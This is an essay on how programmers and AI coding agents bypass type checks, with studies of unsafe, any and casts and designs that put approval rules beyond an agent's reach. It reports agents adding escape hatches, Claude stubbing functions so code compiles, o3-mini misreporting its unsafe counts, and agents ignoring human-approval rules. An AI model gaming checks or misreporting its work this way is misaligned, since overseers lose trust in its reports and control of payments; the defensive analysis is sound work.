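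Go projects show no such decline. Costa and colleagues followed 270 long-running projects that each used `unsafe` at least ten times. Between 2015 and 2019 these projects grew 3.5-fold on average, while the share of their packages that used `unsafe` stayed at about 17%.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The percentages for Rust, Go and Java look similar, but they answer different questions. Even for one language on one date, the rate depends on the question. Evans and colleagues give three answers for the Rust packages of September 2018:

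| Question | Share of packages |
|---|---|
| Does the package itself contain `unsafe`? | 29.4% |
| Could any of its functions end up running unsafe code? | 46–55% |
| Does the package, or anything it depends on, contain `unsafe`? | 73% |

The middle answer is a range because the target of some calls is known only at run time. Evans and colleagues calculated the share once assuming all such calls are safe and once assuming none are. They also treated Rust's standard library as safe, although it contains a great deal of unsafe code and almost every program uses it.

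The share that includes dependencies best describes a refund shop's exposure, since unsafe code in any dependency could corrupt an approval. Evans and colleagues mention the web framework Actix, where the Rust community discovered more than 100 faulty uses of `unsafe` only after a worried user wrote about them online. A shop could build its refund service on such a framework without writing `unsafe` itself. To estimate how much of its own code needs review, the shop would instead count the uses in that code.

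Counting unsafe blocks instead of lines can reverse a comparison. *Crustify* (2026) compares git2, the established Rust interface that Momeu and Sen's agents audited, with a new interface to the same C library, libgit2. The new interface has more unsafe blocks than git2 (2,097 against 1,004) but fewer lines inside them (2,911 against 3,497). It gives each unsafe operation its own narrow block, while git2 has 400 blocks with several operations each, so counting blocks makes the more careful style look worse.

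The rates also depend on which projects a study samples. In 2018, 52.5% of the most downloaded Rust packages used `unsafe`, compared with 29.4% of all Rust packages. Costa and colleagues started from the 3,000 Go projects with the most stars on GitHub, so their 24% may be higher than the rate for Go projects in general.

A few projects with very heavy use also raise the averages. The TypeScript applications in Bogner and Merkel's sample used `any` 261 times on average, but the median was 70 and one application used it 5,326 times. Of the Go projects that used `unsafe`, 57% called it fewer than ten times, while 69 called it more than 100 times.

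### Why programmers use them

Costa and colleagues studied why Go programmers use `unsafe` by reading the code, documentation and commit messages for one file from each of 270 projects. Two researchers classified the files independently, with substantial agreement. Programmers used `unsafe` to communicate with the operating system or C code in 45.7% of the files, and to avoid the overhead of an ordinary type conversion in another 23.6%.

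The usual conversion of this second kind turns text into a list of bytes. Go normally copies the text, because text must never change once created. A programmer can save time by using `unsafe` to skip the copy, but any code that holds the list of bytes can then change the original text. If an approved refund stored its account number in that text, other code could redirect the money after the approval.

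Evans and colleagues asked 20 Rust programmers on Reddit why they used `unsafe`, allowing more than one answer. Performance was the most common reason, at 55%, while 40% found safe Rust too restrictive, 25% found the safe version too long or complicated, and 10%, or two people, had used `unsafe` to make their code compile. That last reason is the most worrying for a mandatory check, because a programmer facing an error at `pay(proposed)` also wants the code to compile. But a survey of 20 volunteers is too small to show how common it is.

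Sources disagree about how often Rust programmers use `unsafe` to call code in other languages. According to the Rust Foundation, most uses of `unsafe` call existing code in other languages, and the package with the most uses gives Rust programs access to Windows. Evans and colleagues found that 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while 65% went to functions written in Rust. Part of the disagreement may come from the counting, because Evans and colleagues count a call to Rust when a program reaches a C library through an unsafe Rust wrapper. In any case, programmers who need foreign code cannot avoid `unsafe`, as *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024) points out.

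Some programmers bypass type checks to work around the limits of the type checker. Astrauskas and colleagues describe a function that splits a list in two and returns a modifiable reference to each half. This is harmless because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler does not distinguish between parts of a list, so it rejects the function. The standard library therefore implements it with a raw pointer in unsafe code. The function is an example of the correct programs that a sound checker must sometimes reject, as Rice's theorem implies.

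In other cases, programmers use the `unsafe` keyword as a precaution. Rust programmers can mark a function `unsafe` to warn callers about a condition that the compiler cannot check, such as a maximum length. Callers must then write `unsafe` too, to acknowledge the condition. Evans and colleagues found that in 84% of packages with such functions, none of the functions contained an unsafe operation. Some programmers may have added the label by mistake, but simply counting the keyword would include all these warnings as escapes from the type checker.

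### How many uses matter

Most of these reasons have nothing to do with security checks. For example, a programmer who makes a database read raw memory for speed is not forging an approval. The counts do not separate such uses from those that bypass a check, so they can't show how often programmers would bypass a typed approval step.

Studies of bugs give a rough idea of how often unsafe code contains them. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes an automatic scan of more than 100,000 Rust packages. The researchers then examined about 10,000 of the packages by hand and confirmed 114 bugs in 83 of them, less than 1%. Momeu and Sen's rate was far higher, at 15 in 16. However, they audited only wrappers around C and C++ libraries, which depend heavily on unsafe code, and their agents could investigate each package in more depth than a scanner.

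*A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem* (2023) analyses 433 vulnerabilities and finds significantly more unsafe functions and blocks in the vulnerable code than in the rest of the same packages, so unsafe code is a good place to look when a package has a vulnerability.

TypeScript's `any` is more weakly linked to recorded faults. In Bogner and Merkel's study, applications that used it more often had slightly more signs of poor code quality and took slightly longer to resolve bugs, but they did not have a higher share of bug-fixing changes. This is weak evidence that bypassing a mandatory check is harmless, because a payment that skips its approval but otherwise works may never prompt a bug report.

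The applications averaged one `any` per 100 lines. At that rate, a refund system of 20,000 lines would have about 200. Only a few of these might be in code that handles payments, but a single `any` in the argument to `pay` is enough to bypass the type check. Banning `any` in the refund module would therefore help the shop more than halving the number of uses across the whole system.

The developers of Tock, an operating system written in Rust, use a similar policy. According to *Tock* (2026), they prohibit `unsafe` in some packages and have kept its use in the kernel low and steady as the kernel has grown. Keeping it low takes continuous maintenance, and where `unsafe` is permitted, developers often use it in new ways. A ban in the source code also needs protection, because developers can override it. Evans and colleagues found a library that configured the compiler to reject `unsafe` and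 then overrode that setting for individual functions.

### How often programmers break ordering rules

A programmer can also skip a required step without using an escape hatch if the types do not enforce the order of steps. Beckman, Kim and Aldrich (2011) searched almost two million lines of open-source Java for object protocols, which are rules about the order in which a program may call an object's methods. About 7% of types defined a protocol, and 13% of classes used such a type. At these rates, a large program probably contains many protocols.

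Java's cryptography library has many protocols, and its compiler enforces almost none of them. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2017), in *CrySL*, designed a language in which experts can write the rules down. This is the order for generating a key:

```
GetInstance, Init?, GenKey
```

The program must obtain a generator, may configure it, and must then generate the key. A separate tool checks these rules with a typestate analysis, but a programmer can compile and release the application without running the tool.

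In the final version of the study, Krüger and colleagues wrote rules for 23 classes and checked 10,000 Android apps that had received an update in 2017. After they excluded code from a few common libraries, 4,349 apps used the cryptography library:

| Type of misuse | Share of apps with at least one |
|---|---|
| Any misuse | 95% |
| A forbidden parameter, such as an outdated algorithm | 90.9% |
| Calls missing or in the wrong order | 66.6% |
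| No evidence that another object did its part | 31.4% |
| A forbidden method | 1.4% |

The fourth row is the closest to a missing witness value. For example, a cipher needs a key from a correctly used key generator, and the tool reports a misuse if it cannot establish where the key came from. One fault can cause several such reports, because every object that depends on the faulty one also fails the test.

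The share of objects with ordering errors was smaller than the share of apps. The tool analysed 40,295 objects and found ordering errors in 4,708 of them, or 12%. More than three quarters of these errors involved a single class for hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Krüger and colleagues attribute most of those to incorrect use of the class's `reset` method. They also note that hashing nothing at all breaks the hashing rule but is not strictly insecure.

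The result also depends on the tool and its rules. A nearly identical experiment in the 2017 preprint found ordering errors in 43% of apps instead of 66.6%. The tool seems fairly accurate. Two of the researchers checked 50 apps by hand and confirmed 25 of its 27 ordering warnings, but also found four errors it had missed.

Some errors involve a required final step. A program that derives a key from a password should finish by calling `clearPassword` so that the password doesn't stay in memory. The tool reported 157 violations of this rule. The researchers inspected three of them, and the call was missing in each. A linear type would have forced the programmer to write the call.

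Ordering rules do not address the most common misuse, which is passing a forbidden parameter. For example, an app may call every method in the right order but hash its data with MD5, an outdated algorithm. Experts also differ on which parameters are bad. *Dealing with Variability in API Misuse Specification* (2021) applies several sets of parameter rules to Android apps, and under the most permissive set, just over 5% of the apps had a misuse.

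Misuse of cryptography libraries is a serious problem, even if the exact rate is uncertain. Krüger and colleagues cite an analysis of 269 published cryptography vulnerabilities, in which developers had misused a library in 223 cases and the library itself was faulty in 46. They also cite surveys in which 65% of Java developers found these libraries hard to use and participants asked for tools that detect misuse. Types that enforced the order of calls would build such a tool into the compiler, provided programmers could work with the types.

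### Whether people can use typestate

Experiments with ordinary static types have had mixed results. *To Type or Not to Type?* describes one in which 49 undergraduates wrote a parser in a language with typed and untyped versions. The types did not significantly improve their speed or their results. In another experiment, 36 participants worked in both Java and the dynamically typed language Groovy. Static types helped with six of nine tasks, which involved using unfamiliar code or fixing type errors. They made no difference when the program had the right types but the wrong behaviour.

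Typestate and linear types require more of the programmer. Obsidian, a language for blockchain programs, has both. Its objects have states, and the compiler prevents a program from accidentally losing an asset, such as a token worth money. In *Obsidian*, Coblenz et al. (2019) ask whether realistic programs share so many objects that the compiler can no longer track their states. In that case, the main benefit of typestate would be to make programmers insert the necessary run-time tests.

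*Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020) compares 20 programmers using Obsidian, which has typestate, or Solidity, the usual language for smart contracts. The Obsidian group completed more of the tasks, and the Solidity group often introduced asset-handling errors that Obsidian's compiler would have caught. People new to typestate can therefore get work done with it, at least in small exercises.

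The results of a casino task were less encouraging. Four Obsidian participants wrote solutions that compiled, but all four treated the tokens as ordinary data. At some point they either created new tokens or discarded existing ones with Obsidian's `disown` operation, instead of passing the same tokens along. Another participant did neither, got stuck in a series of type errors and gave up. In the survey afterwards, participants rated ownership and states as more useful than assets.

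A programmer inside the `refunds` module could make the same mistake by creating a new `ApprovedRefund` instead of passing on the existing one. Hiding the constructor prevents this outside the module, but the four successful participants might then have faced the same type errors as the one who gave up.

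## Repository studies of coding agents bypassing type checks

Coding agents can get around a type error in the same ways as human programmers. Like studies of human code, studies of agents' code count escape hatches but don't identify which checks the agents bypassed.

### Agents and humans in TypeScript

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison between coding agents and human programmers, using AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject). The agents in AIDev are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

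The researchers started with 33,596 pull requests from agents and 5,080 from humans. A pattern-matching program kept those that edited TypeScript files and seemed to involve types, which left 1,083 from agents and 655 from humans. One GPT-4o agent then judged whether each pull request was about types, and a second reviewed its judgement, which left 545 from agents and 269 from humans. On 50 pull requests that two researchers labelled by hand, the pattern-matching program found 85% of the relevant ones, and the GPT-4o stage made no errors.

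Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times. Agents also made more use of type assertions, which are TypeScript's unchecked casts. The results varied between agents:

| Author | `any` added for each one removed | Different advanced type features per pull request | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2.46 | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.34 | 5.50 | 60.3% |
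| Claude Code | More than 1 | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Devin | More than 1 | 5.79 | 42.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | Less than 1 | 5.57 | 33.0% |
| Humans | – | 2.66 | 25.3% |

Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, so its pull requests left the code slightly better typed by this measure. The kind of work may explain the difference, since new features need new types, and a hurried author can fill those in with `any`. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Copilot was the only one of the five agents with more bug fixes (1,993) than new features (1,661) in AIDev's popular projects. Codex had 4,338 fixes and 10,019 features.

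### What "nine times" measures

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents are nine times more prone to use `any`. The difference is statistically significant, but the effect size (Cohen's *d*) is only 0.32, so the two averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. The standard deviation must therefore be about six uses per pull request. Since a count can't fall below zero, a minority of pull requests with many uses must account for much of the agents' average.

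The human average also implies only about 65 additions across all 269 pull requests, so a single large human change that added another 65 would have halved the ratio.

The study counts uses per pull request, not per line or per type annotation. Size alone may not explain the gap, because *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' and humans' pull requests in AIDev differed relatively little in lines added. But agents used more of every type construct that Lee and colleagues counted, including the safe ones. That difference was much more consistent, with an effect size of 1.45. The agents' pull requests probably contained more type code, so the share of it that was `any` could differ from the human share by much less than a factor of nine.

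*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses a better unit, the individual commit. It runs static analysis on the code immediately before and after each commit by an AI assistant, in more than 6,000 repositories, to find which problems the commit introduced and which it fixed. Counting escape hatches this way and dividing by the lines of typed code would be a fair test of the headline claim.

The data are also old for this field, because AIDev's pull requests end on 1 August 2025 and current agents use much stronger models. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether users had asked for strict types. Their figures are decent evidence that agents in mid-2025 often used `any` when nobody stopped them, but a poor estimate of what current agents do in projects that forbid it.

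### Whether reviewers let it through

Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the humans', but they also rejected 42.6% of the agents' and only 2.6% of the humans'. The other 12% of the agents' and 72% of the humans' had neither outcome, presumably because they were still open. The acceptance rates alone therefore don't show that reviewers were more lenient with agents.

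*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), another study of AIDev, excludes open pull requests. Excluding them here too reverses the result, with projects accepting about 52% of the agents' pull requests and 91% of the humans'. The human figure is based on only about 75 decisions, and the outcomes of the open pull requests are unknown. Still, the 1.8-fold advantage for agents when open pull requests are counted is not evidence that reviewers overlook the agents' type errors.

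*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites earlier research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment, but a shop can't count on that for changes to its refund module. The paper also cites a study that found 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code.

### Unsafe code and empty functions in Rust

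Agents now write large amounts of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that came to 800,000 lines of production code. The best public count of unsafe code comes from a similarly large port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from the language Zig in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

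About 4% of the new code sits inside `unsafe` blocks, and 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as a call into a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. Sumner had asked for a faithful translation first and idiomatic Rust later, which helps explain the high number. Zig also has no `unsafe` keyword, so the port labelled risks that were already in the old code. The audit recommends first fixing functions that Rust treats as safe but that can still cause undefined behaviour, which would not reduce the count.

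When Sumner asked for every package in the port to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with stubs, which satisfy the compiler without doing the work. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours. If an agent stubbed `approve` in this way, the code would compile without performing the check, and counting casts and `unsafe` blocks would not reveal it.

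The other problem was a line that compiled, worked in testing and did nothing in the released program. In refund terms, it looked like this:

```
debug_assert!(verify_and_record(&customer));
pay(refund);
```

Rust omits the contents of `debug_assert!` from release builds, whereas the Zig function Claude was translating evaluates its argument in every build. In Bun, the missing step only broke the automatic reloading of some web pages. The same mistake in a refund program would make the identity check run in every test but never for a customer. A witness value prevents this mistake because `pay` requires the value that the check returns.

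In smaller translation studies, rates of unsafe code range from low to high depending on the task and the instructions. In *AdaTrans*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had gpt-4o-mini translate 104 programming exercises from C, using compiler errors to guide repairs. Of the resulting files, 1.19% contained `unsafe`. Such exercises rarely need it because they only read input and print answers. The paper also warns that models often suppress compiler errors they fail to fix.

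*LLM4C2Rust* (Bedell, Siavash and Moin, 2026) translated seven Unix utilities from C to Rust in two stages. The first allowed unsafe code, and the second gave the model extracts from Rust's documentation and told it to make the result safer. Across the seven programs, the second stage cut unsafe lines from 284 to 42 with GPT-4o and from 223 to 32 with GPT-4-Turbo. These models are out of date, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the unsafe code was avoidable.

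The models' counts of their own unsafe operations were unreliable. For one program, o3-mini reported reducing raw pointer uses from 29 to 14, but a compiler check showed a rise from 3 to 14. o3-mini also often added the line that forbids unsafe code to files that still contained some. Teams should therefore use a tool to count unsafe operations rather than rely on the agent's summary.

### Whether typed languages suit coding agents

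Supporters of typed languages argue that strict types help agents more than they tempt them to bypass the checks. Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's lead designers, makes this case in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* and admits to an obvious interest. Matsakis finds that an agent's program can pass the first few tests and then fail the next one in a bizarre way because the agent misunderstood the intended logic. The compiler applies its rules to every line, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Matsakis also quotes a Meta engineer as saying that the company's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. That shows how popular it is to use agents with Rust, though the popularity has other causes, such as Rust's speed.

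Ronacher (2025) reports a worse experience in *In Support Of Shitty Types*. Without type checks, the agent made steady progress and largely ignored the types it wrote. With type checks, it got the program running first, found the type errors late, and then used up much of its context (the text a model can consider at once) fixing them. Checking after every edit used up even more context. Elaborate TypeScript types completely confused the models, which tried many changes that didn't help. Go worked much better because its types are simple and its compiler enforces them.

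Ronacher's tests were informal and used the models of mid-2025. Agents have since coped with far more errors. Bun's port produced about 16,000 compiler errors at one point, and Claude worked through them package by package. In TACIT, too, few programs needed a second attempt. The time checking takes still matters, as Anthropic (2026) explains in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. Mike Krieger of Anthropic, who moved a Python program to TypeScript, ran the compiler in every agent's loop because it took seconds. Sumner ran Rust's compiler only after the translation loop, because it took minutes.

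*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) supports the idea that precise, external error messages help agents. In this controlled experiment, three models repaired violations of a project's architecture rules, with and without findings from a commercial checker. The findings raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points when the repaired code also had to compile. Without the checker, agents usually edited even changes that contained no defect. A type error is the same kind of finding, since it identifies a line and a broken rule.

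A refund shop can easily follow Ronacher's preference for simple types, because `ApprovedRefund` is already simple and a missing approval produces a short, clear error. A type that encoded ten checks in any order would be harder for an agent to repair, and the agent might see a cast as the easier solution. Even with simple types, supporters do not claim that agents write good Rust unaided. In the June 2026 talk *RIIIR*, Matsakis says that agents fail to make the best use of the language's idioms, and witness values are one such idiom.

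### Suppressions that agents declare

Some systems let agents suppress errors openly. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) uses agents to add type checking to old JavaScript programs without changing what the programs do. For each type error, the agent first tries to add or correct a type annotation. If it can't fix the error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserts the comment `@ts-expect-error` with an explanation. It marks actual bugs for human review and adds a neutral note to code that is harmless but can't be typed.

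After every edit, a small program called a hook automatically converts the edited file to plain JavaScript and compares it with the original. If they differ, the hook warns the agent. On two company programs totalling 81,000 lines, the agents dealt with all 633 initial errors in 20 minutes for $25, while an experienced developer had needed a working day. The agents inserted 383 necessary suppressions and 26 that better analysis would have avoided, for example by silencing a bug at its source instead of in several places.

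"Dealt with" thus often meant "suppressed", which is reasonable for an old program that already works but would be dangerous for a missing approval. Adding the approval changes the program's behaviour, so under these rules the agent would suppress the error, mark it as a bug and leave the unapproved payment running until somebody read the note. A shop should make the build fail whenever an error is suppressed on a line that calls `pay`, however well the agent explains it.

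Comparing the compiled JavaScript would catch an agent that deleted the body of `approve`, because the running code would change. It would miss an agent that replaced `pay(refund)` with `pay(refund as ApprovedRefund)`, because TypeScript removes the assertion when it compiles, so the two JavaScript files are identical.

The form of the suppression also matters. In *CodeCureAgent* (2025), one agent classifies each warning from a static-analysis tool and another fixes or suppresses it, for example with the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on its line. TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` is just as broad, since it suppresses every error on the next line, including any introduced later. But the compiler reports an error once that line no longer contains one, so obsolete suppressions don't accumulate.

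### Keeping the rule out of the agent's reach

Telling an agent not to touch the approval step is weak protection. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. The agents mostly followed rules that added a step, such as verifying their work, especially after one message naming the rule they had broken. But no agent held itself to a rule requiring a human's approval, no matter where the project had written it down. Stronger models more consistently kept a finished change when told to drop it. The study recommends a control outside the agent, such as an automated test that blocks the merge or a required human review.

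Types can be that control only if the agent cannot change three things:

| What the agent could edit | What would happen to the refund rule | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The type checker's settings | The compiler stops reporting some errors, or the build ignores them | The build server uses its own copy |
| The module that defines `approve`, `pay` and their types | The program compiles against a weaker rule | Named people must approve every change |
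| The list of allowed exceptions | A new cast or suppression counts as permitted | Only a person can add an entry |

The build must run where the agent cannot alter its result. An agent may still run the compiler on its own machine for quick feedback, but the merge should depend on the server's build.

The shop can also test whether the types still work. Anthropic's guide recommends running a test suite against deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail. Similarly, the shop can write a few compile-fail tests like Symbiont's, with one program that calls `pay(proposed)` and another that uses the same approval twice. If an agent's change makes either program compile, the server rejects the change. These tests need the same protection as the module, and they detect only the weakenings that somebody anticipated. They would not detect a change that made `approve` skip the reviewer.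 Detecting that requires an ordinary test in which the reviewer refuses.

With these protections, an agent can write the rest of the refund system freely. People have to read only changes to the module, the settings and the exceptions. These changes should be rare even if the agent opens dozens of pull requests a day.

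## Large deployments that enforce security checks through types

Google already uses controls that would keep a refund rule out of a coding agent's reach, though they protect web pages and database queries instead of payments. A few reviewed modules contain the dangerous operations, only certain people can add exceptions, and the build rejects any other code that uses those operations. Since 2018 these rules have covered all of Google's JavaScript, which tens of thousands of engineers work on, so they have been tested at a far larger scale than in any experiment with agents. Android, Google's phone operating system, provides a second record, this one of a system whose Rust code can still bypass some checks.

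### How a web page comes to require safe HTML

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack that makes a website run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Suppose a search page inserts the visitor's keyword into the page as HTML, the language of web pages. An attacker can then send somebody a link whose keyword contains a script. When the victim opens the link, their browser runs the script with their access to the site, so the script can read or change private data.

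To prevent this, the page has to make the keyword harmless first. It can escape the text, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters, or sanitise it, which removes any HTML that could run code. Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google made this step mandatory:

```
document.write(keyword)                                    // banned function
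safeDocumentWrite(document, keyword)                       // type error
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(keyword))    // compiles
```

The compiler rejects the first line because Google bans the browser's own function. It rejects the second because the replacement accepts only a `SafeHtml`, and `keyword` is ordinary text. The ban matters as much as the type because without it, programmers could bypass the replacement, just as an agent with its own connection to the bank could bypass `pay`.

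`SafeHtml` is a witness value, and a program can get one in four ways:

- It can use text that a programmer typed into the source code, which an attacker cannot change.
- It can sanitise untrusted text.
- It can fill in a template, a page with gaps, whose software escapes whatever goes into each gap.
- It can call a conversion that accepts any text without checking it.

Five similar types protect against other dangers, such as links that run code when someone follows them. TypeScript compares types by their contents, so any object with the right properties could normally pass as a `SafeHtml`. Google's library prevents this by giving each type a private property, which makes TypeScript treat it as distinct. A refund module in TypeScript would need to do the same for `ApprovedRefund`.

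Google protects database queries in a similar way. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes the type `TrustedSqlString`, which a program can build only from text in its own source code. Customer input goes to the database separately, as a value that the database never treats as a command. A runtime gate could not easily replace this type, because a finished query is a sequence of characters with no record of which ones came from a customer. An approval is easier to check at run time because a gate can look it up.

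### Who approves an exception

The unchecked conversion exists for programs that need HTML none of the safe routes can produce. The compiler also bans this conversion, except in files on a central list controlled by a small security team. To add a file, a programmer submits the code to that team for review. The reviewer first confirms that no safe function can produce the needed HTML, then checks whether the code's structure makes it easy to show that the code is safe, and may ask for changes. Team members take turns answering requests.

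Whenever the team bans another function, it automatically exempts the files that already use that function, so that existing programs still compile. Engineers then either rewrite those files or leave them until a new version of the product replaces them.

Wang and colleagues report how much work the exceptions caused:

| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript files exempt from at least one check | Under 1% of more than a million | End of 2020 |
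| Requests for an exception | Under 8 a week on average | October 2018 to February 2019 |
| JavaScript changes that needed a security review | Under 0.1% | After February 2019 |
| Questions on the internal help forum | About 1 a week | After October 2018 |

Engineers were submitting around 10,000 JavaScript changes a week, so fewer than one in a thousand led to a request for an exception. If coding agents multiplied the changes by twenty and needed exceptions equally often, the team could face 160 requests a week. The low rate also depended on good alternatives. When the compiler rejects a line, it tries to suggest a safe replacement and warns the programmer if the replacement might change what the program does. A coding agent given such a message would have less reason to try to bypass the check with a cast.

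The list exempts whole files, so the compiler would apparently accept a new unsafe line that somebody later adds to a listed file. A refund shop could avoid this by exempting individual lines, or by requiring the named owner to review every later change to an exempted file.

### What happened to the vulnerabilities

One of Google's most actively developed web applications adopted the types early. Its team of a few tens of front-end engineers took about a year to clean up most of the old code. Wang and colleagues counted ten XSS vulnerabilities in its browser code in the year before adoption, two in the year during it and one in the year after. A drop from ten to one is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a team that volunteers early may be unusually careful in other ways, and an application would probably have improved anyway after a bad year.

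The company-wide changes are larger. Kern (2024) recalls in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that ten years earlier, each large application such as Gmail had tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year. By 2024, all the applications built on Google's protected frameworks had a combined total in the low single digits, and those that remained were partly due to old code that was still exempt. Kern later put the figure at less than one report a year across hundreds of complex applications. Over more than a decade, nobody had reported an SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query, in the hundreds of applications that use the typed query functions. Google pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities in its products, so people probably did look for them.

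These are before-and-after records, not experiments. Over the same years, browsers gained other defences and Google deployed other security measures, any of which could have reduced XSS. Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection by separating old code from new. Exempt old code was shrinking, yet it accounted for a growing share of the XSS vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A defence that protected every page equally would have reduced vulnerabilities in old and new code alike, so it would not explain the shift. Better training might, since it would mainly improve new code. But training had failed to prevent these mistakes for years before Google introduced the types, so the types are the more likely explanation.

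### Trusted Types, the version in the browser

Wang and colleagues show that a programmer can evade their compile-time check with a double cast, which gives part of the page an unrelated type so that the compiler no longer detects the forbidden assignment. Google's work led to a web standard, Trusted Types, which prevents much of this evasion by moving the check into the browser, where a cast has no effect.

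A website turns the protection on with a line in the information it sends along with each page. From then on, the browser refuses ordinary text wherever the page could interpret it as code. It accepts a special value instead, which only a policy can create. A policy is a function that the site registers, such as this one:

```
trustedTypes.createPolicy("escape", {
  createHTML: text => text.replace(/</g, "&lt;")
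});
```

The site can also list which policies the browser should allow, so an unlisted policy has no effect. The browser doesn't check whether a policy is any good. It would accept a policy that returned its text unchanged, just as a compiler accepts an `approve` function that tests nothing.

*Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types* (Guðmundsson, 2021) reports that the Trusted Types standard would have prevented at least 61% of the browser-side XSS in Google's bug bounty data. According to PortSwigger, a web security company, Google's engineers found no further XSS of this kind in the applications where they had enforced the standard, including Google Contacts. PortSwigger's report dates from 2021, so it covers at most two years.

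Browsers took longer to adopt the standard. Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome, has supported it since version 83, and Apple's Safari since version 26. *Intent to ship* (Frédéric Wang, 2025) announced that Firefox would turn it on by default from version 148. web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) lists it among the features that became available in all major browser engines that month. Sites still have to turn it on, so browser support does not show how many pages it protects.

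Another drawback of run-time enforcement is that failures happen in front of the user, which compile-time errors avoid. A bug report from the Tor Project, *Trusted Types (Firefox 148 and above) + Web Workers broken on Safer Level*, describes a case in Google Sheets. The privacy extension NoScript tried to modify the page's background scripts to protect the user. The browser correctly applied the Trusted Types rule and blocked the modification, and the spreadsheet stopped working.

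### Rust in Android

Google's web rules make escape hatches rare. Android cannot restrict them as much, because an operating system needs `unsafe` to communicate with hardware and older C code. An approval type relies on memory safety, so a refund shop needs to know whether that guarantee is still worth much when some `unsafe` code is unavoidable.

Around 2019, the Android team began to write new code mainly in memory-safe languages. The table combines figures from The Hacker News (2025), Kern, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*:

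| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The counts are better evidence than the shares, because finding more vulnerabilities of other kinds lowers the memory-safety share even if Rust has no effect. If both columns cover the same vulnerabilities, there were about 70 of other kinds in 2019 and perhaps as many as 160 in 2024. The totals have since grown further. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that that month's updates alone fixed more than 200, so shares from 2026 would be hard to compare with earlier ones.

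Vander Stoep's comparison of Rust with C and C++ gives more direct evidence of how much escape hatches weaken the checks. By November 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate close to 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, was inside `unsafe` blocks, Rust's escape hatch. At the C and C++ rate, those lines alone would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities.

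Because the rate is based on one vulnerability, the true rate could easily be five times higher. People have also had many more years to search the C code. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of several thousandfold. Momeu and Sen found faults in Rust wrappers far more often, but they counted any fault that some program could trigger, while Android counts faults that matter for security in its own products.

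The rules do not seem to have slowed the team down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although nobody assigned the tasks at random.

### A false reason in a reviewed exception

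The one vulnerability in Vander Stoep's count was in an image-reading library, where unsafe code could write past the end of a block of memory. The team fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator places unusable memory after large blocks, so the program crashed instead of corrupting its data. The allocator was a second barrier outside the type system, like a separate payment service that rejects a forged approval.

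A month after Vander Stoep's post, a more instructive flaw was disclosed in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that passes messages between Android's programs. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), one unsafe line removed a record from a list. The programmer had justified the line with a comment saying that such a record is only ever in its owner's list or in no list. The comment was wrong because another function moved all the records to a temporary list, released the lock that kept other threads out, and then went through the records one by one. If another thread removed a record at that moment, both threads changed the same pointers and corrupted memory.

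Nothing in the unsafe line showed the problem, because the mistake was in a different function. This is why Kern recommends reviewing the whole module around a risky operation. In the refund shop, a reviewer who looked only at the function that creates an `ApprovedRefund` might miss a change elsewhere in the module that alters the refund afterwards.

In a comment published in LWN's *Quotes of the week*, senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman describes the flaw as the first recorded vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. He adds that it only causes a crash and that the project recorded 159 vulnerabilities in C code on the same day. That comparison overstates Rust's advantage, since the kernel contains far more C.

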